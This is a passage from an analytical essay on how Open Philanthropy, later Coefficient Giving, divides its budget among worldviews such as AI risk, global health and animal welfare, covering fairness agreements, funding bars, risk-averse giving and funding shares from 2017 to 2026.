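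Conventional grants may also help a funder avoid deceiving itself. In 2018 Karnofsky wanted to reserve some money for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that does not depend on exotic reasoning. He admitted that if he had never studied AI risk, he would instinctively distrust a foundation that gave nothing to such charity. Other board members, including Tuna and Moskovitz, mostly did not share that explanation, but they would probably have agreed that they would worry more about deceiving themselves without such giving.

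Most of these benefits require a serious programme in each cause, but not a large share of the budget. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2018 that attracting the best staff and grantees took about $20 million a year in some policy causes and less in other causes. Ten programmes of that size would cost $200 million a year, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. A longtermist could support all ten as useful investments and still want the other four-fifths to go to longtermist causes.

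Practical benefits can also keep a weak programme funded. In January 2018 Karnofsky was inclined to keep funding criminal justice reform at its current level for several more years, partly because it would produce visible results to learn from and had helped Open Philanthropy meet outside donors. Open Philanthropy did learn something, but it spent a lot of money to do so, and the following year the programme's estimated return fell well short of the new bar.

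Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a broader institutional defence in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. She described the organisation as a bet on careful, intellectual philanthropy of a kind nobody had tried before, and argued that the whole experiment should not depend on one narrow idea of what such philanthropy means. She said its longtermist staff were trying to reason their way to better goals, as philosophers would, while its near-termist staff were trying to work as economists would, comparing hundreds of possible causes and calculating which did the most good per dollar.

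Cotra compared the longtermist argument to a "train going to crazy town", with near-termists getting off before it reaches the conclusion that only the risk of extinction matters. She did not claim that a rigorous philosophical argument justified getting off there. Berger has taken a similar view. In an interview quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, he said he trusts philosophy "a little bit less", so he does not treat the lack of a rigorous defence as decisive.

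Dividing money among worldviews is a sensible way to run an institution whose founders may be wrong about ethics. It is less convincing as advice to a donor, who could back the philosophers and the economists through separate organisations, or back only one group. In defending the approach, Cotra also gives great weight to the experiment's success, which matters only if the experiment eventually helps people or animals more than the alternatives would.

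### The wish to be sure of making a difference

Many donors divide their money because they don't want to find out that all of it achieved nothing, a reason that Open Philanthropy rejected. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a donor named Mustafa with $1,000 to give. He is choosing between a charity that distributes malaria nets and one that treats parasitic worms, and thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money instead of giving it all to one charity lowers his chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%, if the two outcomes are independent.

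Some theories of rational choice allow such caution. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a person may give an uncertain gain less weight than its probability, for instance by squaring the probability so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. Suppose two charities each have an independent 50% chance of working, and $1,000 does 10 units of good at a charity that works. Giving it all to one charity is worth 2.5 units. If Mustafa splits it, he has a 75% chance of at least 5 units and a 25% chance of 5 more. Squaring both chances gives a value of about 3.1, so he prefers to split, although both choices produce 5 units on average.

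Greaves and colleagues object that this kind of caution is about the donor's own contribution, when a benevolent person should care about how well the world goes. Their main example involves a coin toss. Suppose a funder can make one of two grants, and the world ends up with this much good in it:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 10 | 0 |
| First grant | 20 | 10 |
| Second grant | 10 | 21 |

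The first grant adds 10 units whichever way the coin lands. The second adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so a funder who badly wants to make a difference will choose the first. But the first grant leaves the world with an equal chance of 10 or 20 units, and the second leaves it with an equal chance of 10 or 21, so the second is plainly better for everyone except a funder who wants credit.

Cautious donors can also defeat each other's aims. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to, say, losing a tenth of a life. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one will succeed. Each cautiously chooses the safe project, and together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four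 lives for certain.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also rejects risk aversion when the choice affects other people's welfare, though he allows that donors may have other reasons to support several charities. A reader of *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* gives an example. One option has a 60% chance of helping two people and otherwise helps nobody. The other is certain to help one of the two, chosen by a coin flip. A cautious donor may choose the second option, but both people would prefer the first because it gives each a 60% chance of help instead of 50%.

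The essay that prompted this comment shows that a funder can also have reason to split its money out of a different kind of caution. Suppose one cause does between 0 and 3 units of good per dollar and another does between 0 and 1. A funder that wants to minimize its largest possible shortfall from the best choice would give 75% to the first cause and 25% to the second. But these shares depend entirely on the upper limits, which are largely invented, by the essay's own account. If the funder set longtermism's limit at a trillion, it would again give longtermism almost everything.

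The wish to be sure of making a difference would rule out giving to reduce AI risk. Greaves told 80,000 Hours that people who want this should not work on preventing extinction, because the chance that their own contribution decides the outcome is minuscule. Donors who are cautious about the state of the world may want more protection against catastrophe, although Greaves and her co-authors say that this kind of caution can also support the opposite conclusion. *Better difference-making views* considers revised versions of the wish to make a difference that avoid some of the objections to it. Several could favour risky bets such as longtermism even more strongly than ordinary expected value does.

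Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling the wish immoral, and they consider whether it might be part of wanting a meaningful life. Karnofsky valued a hit for what it would teach Open Philanthropy and show to others, so his hope that work in ten causes would produce at least one is a different wish, though it can sound similar. If a funder could learn just as much by studying other foundations' grants, it would have one less reason to divide its money, but a donor afraid of achieving nothing would still want to divide it as much as before.

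## How the shares are meant to be set

These arguments don't determine what percentage of the money each worldview should get. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy outlined a tentative procedure for setting the shares. Staff would divide the money into buckets, each with its own test for a good grant. They would weigh how credible each worldview was, then adjust its share for how much good was at stake and for deals that people holding the different worldviews might have made with each other. They would add minimum budgets for certain practical purposes and phase in large changes over several years. Tuna and Moskovitz, as the funders of Good Ventures, would make the final decision.

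Buckets allow staff to follow one set of assumptions without imposing it on the whole budget. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky imagined a bucket in which preventing an existential catastrophe counted for as much as preventing a trillion trillion trillion early deaths. No malaria grant could match that, but staff would apply the figure only to that bucket's money.

### Credibility and stakes

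Open Philanthropy suggested measuring a worldview's credibility by the probability that staff would endorse it after long reflection. In its example, staff give one worldview an 80% chance and another 20%. But the second worldview's opportunities, if it is right, are 1,000 times as good as the first's would be if that one were right.

Dividing the money by credibility alone gives the first worldview 80% and the second 20%. If they are compared on a common metric instead, the first is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the second is worth 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so the second looks 250 times as good and gets all the money.

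Open Philanthropy was unsure how far a common metric made sense, so it expected to compromise by giving the second worldview more than 20% of the budget but less than all of it. If staff averaged the two answers, the second worldview would get 60%. If they gave the common metric a quarter of the weight, that worldview would get 40%. On a budget of $1 billion, the difference is $200 million, and neither the probabilities nor the figure of 1,000 helps to choose between the two weightings.

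Under simple averaging, even cutting the stakes by a factor of 100 would leave both shares unchanged. The second worldview's opportunities would then be only ten times as good as the first's, but the common metric would still favour them, by 2 to 0.8.

### Fairness agreements

The next adjustment treats the worldviews as separate parties who can bargain. They don't know which causes will turn out to be important, neglected and tractable, just as the parties in Karnofsky's earlier story about a fortune did not know who would be rich.

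Open Philanthropy's example is a deal about the risk that civilisation permanently collapses within 100 years. The longtermist buckets get extra money if the risk proves to be above some agreed level, and the near-termist buckets get it if the risk proves to be below another.

Both sides can gain from such a deal without accepting each other's idea of what counts as good. Suppose each starts with $50 million, and high risk and low risk are equally likely. A longtermist dollar does 10 units of good if the risk is high and 1 if it is low, while a near-termist dollar does the same good either way. They agree that the near-termist will hand over $20 million if the risk is high and receive $30 million if it is low. The near-termist then has $55 million on average instead of $50 million, and the longtermist's expected good rises from 275 million units to 360 million.

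Open Philanthropy proposed to act as though the worldviews had made such a deal at some earlier point, when they knew less, and called this a fairness agreement.

Karnofsky thought that if Open Philanthropy was right about transformative AI, the present was an unusually good time to influence civilisation's long-run prospects. Few other philanthropists were trying to do so. Longtermists had therefore found better opportunities than they might have expected, so the imagined deal favoured AI by owing them more money. But staff had already raised the longtermist share because of the same facts about AI when they considered the stakes. Open Philanthropy noted that the adjustment for stakes could itself take the form of a fairness agreement, in which case staff should be careful not to count it twice.

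A harder problem is deciding what anyone would have expected beforehand. If the risk of collapse turns out to be 10%, someone who had expected 1% should give longtermists more money, but someone who had expected 30% should give them less.

In her 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said her favourite solution to this problem was to ask what had surprised people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy since about 2010, such as how cheaply a donor could help chickens. Wiblin objected that this starting point seemed arbitrary. If the parties had bargained at the beginning of the universe, before knowing how big it would be, the result could even go against longtermists, because they would have traded away almost all their money in smaller universes to have more in the very largest. Cotra suggested letting fairness agreements govern perhaps a quarter of the money, and applying reasoning this exotic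 to only part of that quarter.

She also mentioned agreements about the future, which are easier to defend. Staff could agree now to give longtermist work more funding if AI risk proves larger or more tractable than they currently think. They would then have a record of their expectations instead of having to reconstruct them later.

### The shares expected in 2018

Open Philanthropy had not yet carried out the full procedure, but it described some likely results. Longtermist work would probably get at least half of the available capital. That work would include AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and could extend to reducing the chance of war between major powers or improving how governments decide on new technology. Karnofsky expected longtermist work to get this share even though he remained sceptical of the moral views most favourable to longtermism. Farm animal welfare would also get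 a substantial allocation, but he gave no figure.

Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for at least five years. Open Philanthropy based the science figure on conversations with scientific advisers. It wanted a varied programme that included basic research, because it thought it would otherwise struggle to attract the best advisers and grantees.

A further 10% or so would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky had explained part of his reasoning about a year earlier, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016). When unconventional work looked extremely cost-effective to him, he worried that he might be misguided in some fundamental way. He did not think a probability estimate could settle this worry, and dividing the money between conventional and unconventional work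 seemed more sensible to him.

He also saw straightforward charity as a costly and therefore credible sign of good values. Ten percent of a $10 billion fortune is $1 billion, which is a lot to spend this way if longtermism is correct. A bucket for helping people in the near term would not necessarily send the same signal, because its staff might find that an unusual project, even one to prevent a global catastrophe, helped people alive today more than GiveWell's charities did.

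The 10% was a threshold, not an estimate of how much good the charities would do. Karnofsky thought less than 1% would clearly be too little to show a serious commitment, and more than half would clearly be too much if other grants seemed likely to do far more good. If other buckets already gave GiveWell's charities 10%, he saw no need to add more.

Open Philanthropy split the allocation in two. It would give 5% of each year's total to straightforward charity, because past generosity does not show that a donor is still committed. The second part was a flexible pool of 5% of its capital, which could be spent faster or more slowly. According to Karnofsky (2018), in *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, GiveWell aimed in 2018 to spend the pool within 15 years, and the two parts together came to $64 million for its top charities that year.

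These commitments would not all fit easily into a small budget. At $200 million a year, longtermist work would take $100 million, science and policy another $100 million, and straightforward charity $20 million. That would exceed the budget by $20 million before any money went to animals. But one grant could serve two purposes, as research on pandemics does. The percentages for longtermist work and straightforward charity also applied to all the capital available over many years rather than to each year's spending.

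### Slow changes and the final decision

Karnofsky's views on the best allocation changed often. In 2016 he calculated that the difference between giving GiveWell's charities as much as possible and as little as possible could exceed $100 million a year. Switching whenever he changed his mind would have made it very hard for charities and other donors to plan. He therefore proposed reviewing the allocations about once a year, keeping to them in between, and making any cuts gradually. He was less worried about rapid increases, because Open Philanthropy was still giving less than it intended to.

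Cutting a programme gradually costs more than cutting it all at once. If staff decide that a $40 million-a-year programme should get only $20 million, and they cut it by $5 million each year, they spend an extra $30 million. This may be worth the money, since grantees have hired people and signed leases expecting support, but it delays the benefits of the better decision.

To set the shares, Open Philanthropy considered using a shared spreadsheet, as GiveWell does for its cost-effectiveness estimates. Staff would enter their own probabilities and preferred budgets, discuss their differences, and give the donors the median answers with a summary of the main disagreements. Cotra doubted that the most and least longtermist staff would differ by more than a factor of two in the share they gave longtermism, but within that range one person could still say 45% and another 90%. The median would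 also depend on whom the organisation had hired, so a funder that recruited many longtermists could mistake their agreement for evidence.

### Spending money within a bucket

Once a bucket has its money, staff can compare grants by a single standard. They try to equalise marginal returns by using a common funding bar, so that the last dollar given to one programme does as much good as the last dollar given to any other. Suppose one health programme's weakest grants produce 2,000 of Coefficient Giving's units of value per dollar and another's produce 1,000. Moving $1 million from the second to the first would gain a billion units, or about 10,000 years of healthy life.

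The bar also helps staff decide whether to give now or save. Saved money will eventually pay for extra grants at the bottom of the bucket's list, and Open Philanthropy called the value of those grants its "last dollar". A grant is worth making today if it is more valuable than those later grants.

In 2016 Karnofsky made a rough estimate for the organisation as a whole. He imagined four separate ways it might later find grants five times as good as GiveWell's top charities, and gave each a 10% chance. The chance of at least one succeeding is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the money achieved nothing in every other case, saving it would be worth 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as giving it to the charities straight away. Karnofsky called this guess unstable. Since 2018 each bucket has had its own last dollar, so a better opportunity to help hens no longer counts against a malaria grant.

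In 2019, the global health bar rose from about 100 units per dollar, the estimated value of giving cash to very poor people, to roughly 1,000. In 2021, Open Philanthropy kept that figure but doubled the value it put on a year of healthy life. For GiveWell's usual mix of health and income benefits, this effectively lowered the bar by about 20%.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* explains that Open Philanthropy raised its bar for cost-effectiveness because a fall in the stock market in 2022 left less money to give. The bar rose from between 1,100 and 1,200 units per dollar in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a new bar of about 1,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for $100. This replaces the 2,000 in the organisation's general guide to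 cost-effectiveness. The organisation lowered the bar mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more money to give in future.

A grant worth 1,500 units per dollar would therefore have failed in 2025 and passed by late 2026. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was not confident that either the bar or its estimates of grants' value were within a factor of two of the truth, so such a grant might have been above or below the correct bar.

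When the bar falls, funding grows more for some programmes than for others. In 2021 Open Philanthropy assumed that doubling the total funding for GiveWell's charities would reduce the value of the next dollar by 23%. For research and advocacy, it expected a reduction closer to half. On those assumptions, halving the bar justifies about 6.3 times as much funding for GiveWell's charities but only twice as much for research and advocacy. This difference is why Open Philanthropy came to expect that straightforward charity would get modestly more than 10%, and it helps explain why its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations rose from $175 million to $1 billion.

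GiveWell still sets a higher bar than Coefficient Giving. GiveWell now looks for grants six times as good as cash transfers, while Coefficient Giving calculates that its own bar is equivalent to about 4.5 times. If GiveWell's bar doesn't fall further, Coefficient Giving will consider raising its own or moving more money to GiveWell. Berger also sees modest value in GiveWell's safer grants as an extra form of worldview diversification. His colleague Otis Reid thinks the bar already accounts for those grants' advantages, so the disagreement over straightforward charity continues within the global health bucket.

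Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. That is a reason to spend the global health money sooner.

Longtermist grants have no comparable bar. In 2021, Cotra estimated the longtermist last dollar at $200 trillion per "world saved", or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed. She had in mind research that would speed up the response to new pathogens, and she considered the figure conservative. To be worthwhile at that price, the $160 million grant to Resolution would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about one in 1.25 million, which is too small a change to measure.

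A conservative figure is useful mainly for rejecting grants. If the last dollar will really do at least this much good, any grant that does less should wait, but a grant that looks slightly better than the figure may still do less good than the money could do later. The figure is also little help in deciding how to divide money between buckets. Spread over the 8 billion people alive today, $200 trillion is $25,000 per life, while Open Philanthropy estimated in 2021 that saving a young child's life through GiveWell's charities cost $6,000 to $7,000. Longtermists would reply that most of the people they hope to help have not been born.

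### Worldview investigations

Several steps in the procedure depend on beliefs that outsiders had little chance to check. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began what it called worldview investigations, in which staff would examine the debatable beliefs behind its choice of causes and set out the arguments on both sides. One example Karnofsky gave was the chance of transformative AI by 2036. He expected to avoid major growth in total giving while the investigations were under way. This was reasonable for causes that could wait, but risky for AI if the technology arrived early.

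Cotra studied when transformative AI might arrive, which she considered about the most urgent factual question affecting the budget. Her report combined four estimates: how much computation training a transformative system would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend.

She based the first estimate on biological comparisons, ranging from the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up to all the computation involved in evolving the human brain. She thought the answer most likely lay in between. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that a computer would probably need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second to match the brain, so this input alone could vary by a factor of 10,000.

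Her report was meant to persuade sceptical academics that transformative AI might be only a few decades away. Before she published it, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that impressed many of them. Some then told her that her estimated dates were too late. Even if a two-year investigation improves a funder's reasoning, its conclusions can be out of date by the time it is published.

Cotra also studied how large the future might be, because the longtermist case is much stronger if civilisation spreads beyond Earth and becomes safer as a result. She found this plausible, especially if human minds could run on computers small enough to send to other stars. Her remaining doubts might halve the expected value of the far future, but that makes almost no difference when one cause is estimated to be millions of times better than another.

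Some stranger arguments affected Cotra more. According to the doomsday argument, people who live very early in human history should suspect that that history will be short, because most people in a long history would live much later. Cotra reached no firm conclusion, but thinking about such arguments made her less willing to follow the longtermist case to its conclusion. Her credence in longtermism as a guide to action may have fallen even though no figure in the case for it had changed much.

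Research can settle questions of value only indirectly, if at all, and the procedure has no rule for converting research findings into budget shares. If staff raised their probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 10% to 50%, increasing longtermism's share from half to either 60% or 80% would be consistent with the 2018 text.

### The present arrangement

By 2021, according to Cotra, Open Philanthropy was moving from three large buckets towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller ones. Staff would estimate each bucket's cost-effectiveness in its own units, then argue about less tangible qualities, such as how soon they would get feedback and how easily they might be deceiving themselves. For example, machine-learning degrees for inexperienced people who hope to work on AI safety and faster vaccine manufacturing can both serve longtermist aims, but the vaccine work does better on those qualities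 because staff can watch its progress and rely on established experts.

Coefficient Giving still has no precise formula for the shares, and it accepts that reasonable people will weigh the worldviews differently. It advises some donors on how to divide their money across all its causes, while others choose a single fund. These donors' choices change the overall shares. Suppose Good Ventures provides $800 million of a $1 billion budget and gives half to AI, while the other donors give their $200 million entirely to AI. AI then gets 60% of the total. To bring that back to half, Good Ventures would have to give AI only 37.5% of its own money. Whether it should depends on whether the shares are meant to reflect the judgement of the couple behind Good Ventures or to govern all the money Coefficient Giving directs.

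## What AI risk, global health and animal welfare have received

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy expected longtermist work to get at least half of its available capital and GiveWell's recommendations to get about a tenth. Checking those expectations takes some piecing together, because Coefficient Giving no longer publishes a full breakdown of its giving by cause. This table combines figures from annual reviews, budget announcements and one outside total:

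| Share of giving | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 17% | 26% | 35% | 38% |
| Other catastrophic risks | 10% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 39% | 13% | about 10% | 38% |
| Farm animal welfare | 9% | unpublished | unpublished | unpublished |
| Everything else | 25% | 56% | 48% | 18% |

### What each figure includes

*Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* (Karnofsky, 2018) lists 2017 grants that add up to about $232 million. AI risk received about $40 million, of which $30 million was the OpenAI grant. Without that grant, AI's share would have been 5%. The other catastrophic risks were mainly pandemics and climate change, and the "everything else" category covered scientific research, criminal justice reform and support for effective altruism. About 60% of the total went to GiveWell's charities, scientific research and criminal justice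 reform, which together roughly match what Open Philanthropy later called global health and wellbeing.

The AI figures for 2024 and 2025 are $168 million and $351 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They cover technical safety research, security and field-building, which includes training new researchers. Funding for technical research rose from $46 million to $157 million. The figures exclude AI governance, so the table puts it under "everything else", along with farm animals, science and economic growth. Biosecurity, the only other catastrophic risk with a published figure, received $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025.

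The 2024 shares are based on a total of $650 million, from the encyclopaedia entry *Coefficient Giving*, and the 2025 shares on a round $1 billion. The actual totals were somewhat higher. GiveWell's 2025 share is based on the yearly average of a three-year, $300 million commitment.

The 2026 column is a projection. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI that year. It committed $352 million to AI in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had also already committed over $150 million to biosecurity. It has promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. The projection assumes everything else stays at its 2025 level of about $484 million, although Coefficient Giving says it is also expanding its work on farm animals and global health.

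These sums exceed the $2 billion that Smith reported the organisation was on track to give in 2026. The figures may count different things, since a commitment made in one year can fund several years of work. For example, a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three years.

### Gaps in the public record

Farm animal welfare received about $20 million in 2017, but the later reviews don't give a total. One reader of Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) complained that it covered the split between global health and catastrophic risks but not how much of the global health share went to animals.

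Outside tallies help only a little. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Jacco, 2025) adds up grants from several funders connected with effective altruism. A commenter calculated from the original data that funding fell by 23% for animal welfare between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13% for longtermist work and 9% for global health. Jacco later added more sources and withdrew the conclusion that total funding was declining.

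Most such tallies rely on Open Philanthropy's grants database, which has never been complete. A reader of *Open Philanthropy's allocation by cause area* could find only about $350 million of the roughly $450 million given in 2021. According to a reply, most of the missing grants were awaiting publication. Single grants can also distort the yearly totals. AI spending seemed to grow and shrink repeatedly, largely because of one very large grant to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

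By 2025 the database had become "increasingly inaccurate", according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), partly because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. A commenter warned Jacco that it might lack as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. If AI and biosecurity received $416 million of $1 billion, for example, their share was 42%, but it would appear to be only 26% if the database left out half of that money and listed all other grants.

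### Whether longtermist work got half

In 2017, AI and the other catastrophic risks received 28% of the money, or 31% if grants to effective altruist groups also count as longtermist. The share was about 30% in 2024 and 42% in 2025. Counting grants for AI governance would raise the 2024 and 2025 shares. It would have taken about $127 million of these grants to bring the share to half in 2024 and about $84 million in 2025, so longtermist work probably fell short of half in 2024 but may have reached it in 2025.

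The 2018 expectation was for all available capital, though, not each year's budget, and Open Philanthropy thought its yearly giving might not peak for ten years or more, so a low longtermist share in the early years is compatible with it. Suppose a foundation has $20 billion to give over its lifetime and gives a third of the first $8 billion to longtermist work. It can still bring that work's share of the total to half by giving it 61% of the remaining $12 billion.

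The growing number of donors makes it harder to test whether Good Ventures itself has met the 2018 expectation. Over $200 million in 2025 came from outside Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy had already warned that it could not treat such donors' money as interchangeable. A donor who joins a fund against lead poisoning, for example, has not offered that money to AI safety. AI and biosecurity received 52% of Good Ventures' $800 million if none of the $200 million went to those causes, and 27% if all of it did. Nobody outside the organisation can work out the actual share without knowing how the other donors divided their money.

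### Why AI spending grew slowly

Open Philanthropy did not expect to reach half immediately. In his review of 2017, Karnofsky described longtermist work as generally "less shovel-ready" than near-termist work and considered reserving money for it. A reserve made sense if good projects would appear later, but much of the money might still be unspent when transformative AI arrived.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy thought its spending on technical AI safety in 2024 had been too slow, partly because it had struggled to hire qualified senior staff. It had looked outside the organisation for an experienced person to lead the work and failed to find one. Peter Favaloro, who took over the programme in late 2024, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held it back. But he wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

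More grantmakers might have solved that second problem by finding founders and helping them start organisations, which takes far more time per dollar than reading applications. Reading applications faster would not have solved it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each directs $17 million to $33 million on average. According to Coefficient Giving, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year.

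Open Philanthropy also attributed its slow spending to disappointment with the results of its earlier technical grants. This is some evidence that a hits-based funder can respond to failure even in AI safety, where success is hard to measure. But the organisation later decided it had held back too long, because more capable models were making safety experiments more useful.

Funding also depended on the preferences of Good Ventures, which in 2024 stopped funding some kinds of work within the causes it supported. A commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* (2024) understood that Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, had lost Good Ventures' support, and thought many kinds of AI safety work had too. The thread does not show how much money was involved. Other funders could replace some of the money, but the episode shows that a cause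 can get a large share of funding while its donors rule out some of the work within it.

### The surge for GiveWell

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. It expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving that year, which implies a total somewhat below $1.75 billion. By July 2026 it had raised the commitment to $1 billion, more than twice the $418 million that GiveWell granted from all its donors in 2025. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) says GiveWell's grants in 2026 will probably approach or exceed $1 billion.

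This decision changes the answer to the 2018 question. If GiveWell received the original $175 million and the other 2026 figures stayed the same, AI and biosecurity would get about 64% of the money. With $1 billion for GiveWell, they get about 44%, although they lose no grants. Coefficient Giving describes the increase as a one-off surge, so their share may rise again.

The lower funding bar for global health explains much of the increase, but Coefficient Giving had already changed how it compared its own grants with GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how researchers from each organisation assessed some of the other's grants. The two organisations rated GiveWell's grants nearly the same, but Coefficient Giving rated its own grants about three times as highly as GiveWell did.

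Coefficient Giving gave both teams' views equal weight and raised a correction factor in GiveWell's favour from 1.18 to 1.6, an increase of 36%. It also concluded that health made up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, rather than the 50% it had assumed. Because it gives health 25% more weight than GiveWell does, this added 6%. Together the changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better (1.36 × 1.06 = 1.44), although the programmes had not improved. Much of the adjustment came from taking GiveWell's scepticism about hits-based grants more seriously.

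Some readers thought the surge was a mistake. *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* (2026) argued that over ten years, money for AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do more good than money for global health. One reply was that the funder now had so much money that the causes hardly competed for it. This is a good answer for 2026 if a shortage of grantmakers would have left the $1 billion unspent, but it is weaker over the life of the fortune, because money spent on vaccines this year can't pay for AI safety in 2030. Berger acknowledged in his 2025 letter that the organisation still had to make some budget decisions in which one worldview's gain was another's loss.

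### New money from AI companies

The AI boom could bring in far more money than Good Ventures has. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, those shares are worth $75 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company matched some early employees' donations three to one. OpenAI's foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion.

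It is unclear how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic says much of its safety research will stay inside the company, and it names AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks the future money for global health into three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that donors will soon give away, and the share of those gifts that will go to global health. The same method works for AI safety. If the relevant donors own $200 billion in shares, soon give away 10% and send 10% of that to AI safety, AI safety gets $2 billion. If each number is half as large, it gets $250 million.

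Even the smaller sum would make AI safety less neglected. Suppose the field receives $1 billion a year and new donors add $2 billion. Under Karnofsky's rule of thumb that ten times the money does about twice the good, the next dollar would then do 46% as much good as before.

An existing funder may therefore want to give less. Suppose it thinks that AI safety funding does more good than cash transfers until the field receives $1 billion a year, and that the value of cash transfers barely falls as spending rises. It should then give $400 million if other donors supply $600 million, nothing if they supply the full $1 billion, and spend the rest of its money elsewhere. A funder that keeps a separate budget for each worldview would probably look first for other longtermist work, such as biosecurity, which still gets far less than AI. It would need some agreement between worldviews, or a common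 scale for comparing them, to justify moving the money to malaria or hen welfare.

New donors may also avoid some of the work that Coefficient Giving supports. Anthropic says its fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. People whose wealth depends on AI companies may be reluctant to fund critics of those companies or campaigns for strict regulation. That work could remain neglected even if technical research were fully funded.

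### Whether bigger opportunities have opened

Coefficient Giving is spending more on AI even though it expects this new money, partly because it thinks the opportunities have improved. In early 2025 its staff concluded that better models had made experimental safety research easier, and that the field, which once lacked useful research directions, now mainly lacked funding and talent. Some research teams can now use far more money, for instance to buy computing power or pay salaries that compete with those of AI companies. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made date from 2026.

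Better opportunities can offset diminishing returns. If funding for AI safety triples, the work must become about 2.2 times as valuable at each level of spending for the next dollar to do as much good as before. Coefficient Giving's growth is weak evidence that this has happened. The organization sees this growth as a sign that it is finding more good projects, and says it still turns many down. But it also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Both changes would raise spending even if the projects were no better.

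A stronger argument is that money given early can do more good. If a field has $1 billion now and will have $3 billion next year, the same rule implies that a dollar does about 2.2 times as much good now as it will then. Organisations also need time to hire and plan, so early grants can help them use later donations well. In March 2026 Berger still thought AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By September his organisation was on track to nearly triple its AI giving.

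### Reliance on AI share prices

This plan could fail if the new money doesn't arrive. Coefficient Giving says much of the funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets", which it does not name. It thinks this funding is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero. If little or none arrives, organisations that expanded on its advice could have to cut staff.

Good Ventures' fortune may carry some of the same risk. Its available assets rose by about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. A reply to Dalva attributed the larger budget to growth in Moskovitz's portfolio and to money expected from Anthropic. Nobody in the thread broke down the portfolio, so it is unclear how much it depends on AI.

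Dividing grants among worldviews does not protect against this risk, because every bucket draws on the same fortune. Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, with 60% in AI-related stocks. If those stocks lose half their value, the foundation loses $6 billion, and each bucket shrinks by 30% if the budget is still divided in the same proportions.

The loss would hurt some causes more than others. If share prices fell because AI had stalled, safety research would be less urgent, but children would still need malaria nets. They might need them for longer, since the world would not get the wealth that Coefficient Giving thinks safe transformative AI could bring. Prices could also fall while the technology kept improving, for instance because competition wiped out the companies' profits. AI safety would then lose much of its funding even though the danger was just as great.

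## Whether a divided budget contradicts itself

Coefficient Giving doubts that lives saved, animals spared and catastrophes prevented can be measured on a common scale. It still has to decide how much to spend on each, and those decisions imply an exchange rate between them. Nuño Sempere argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that if a funder fixes each cause's share of the budget in advance, the implied rate will change from year to year for no moral reason, and the funder will waste money.

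Suppose a funder gives the same sums to global health and animal welfare every year. In the first year, $5,000 will either save one human life or avert 50,000 years of animal suffering. In the second year the animal grants are less promising, and $5,000 averts only 25,000 years. The funder could move $5,000 from people to animals in the first year and move it back in the second:

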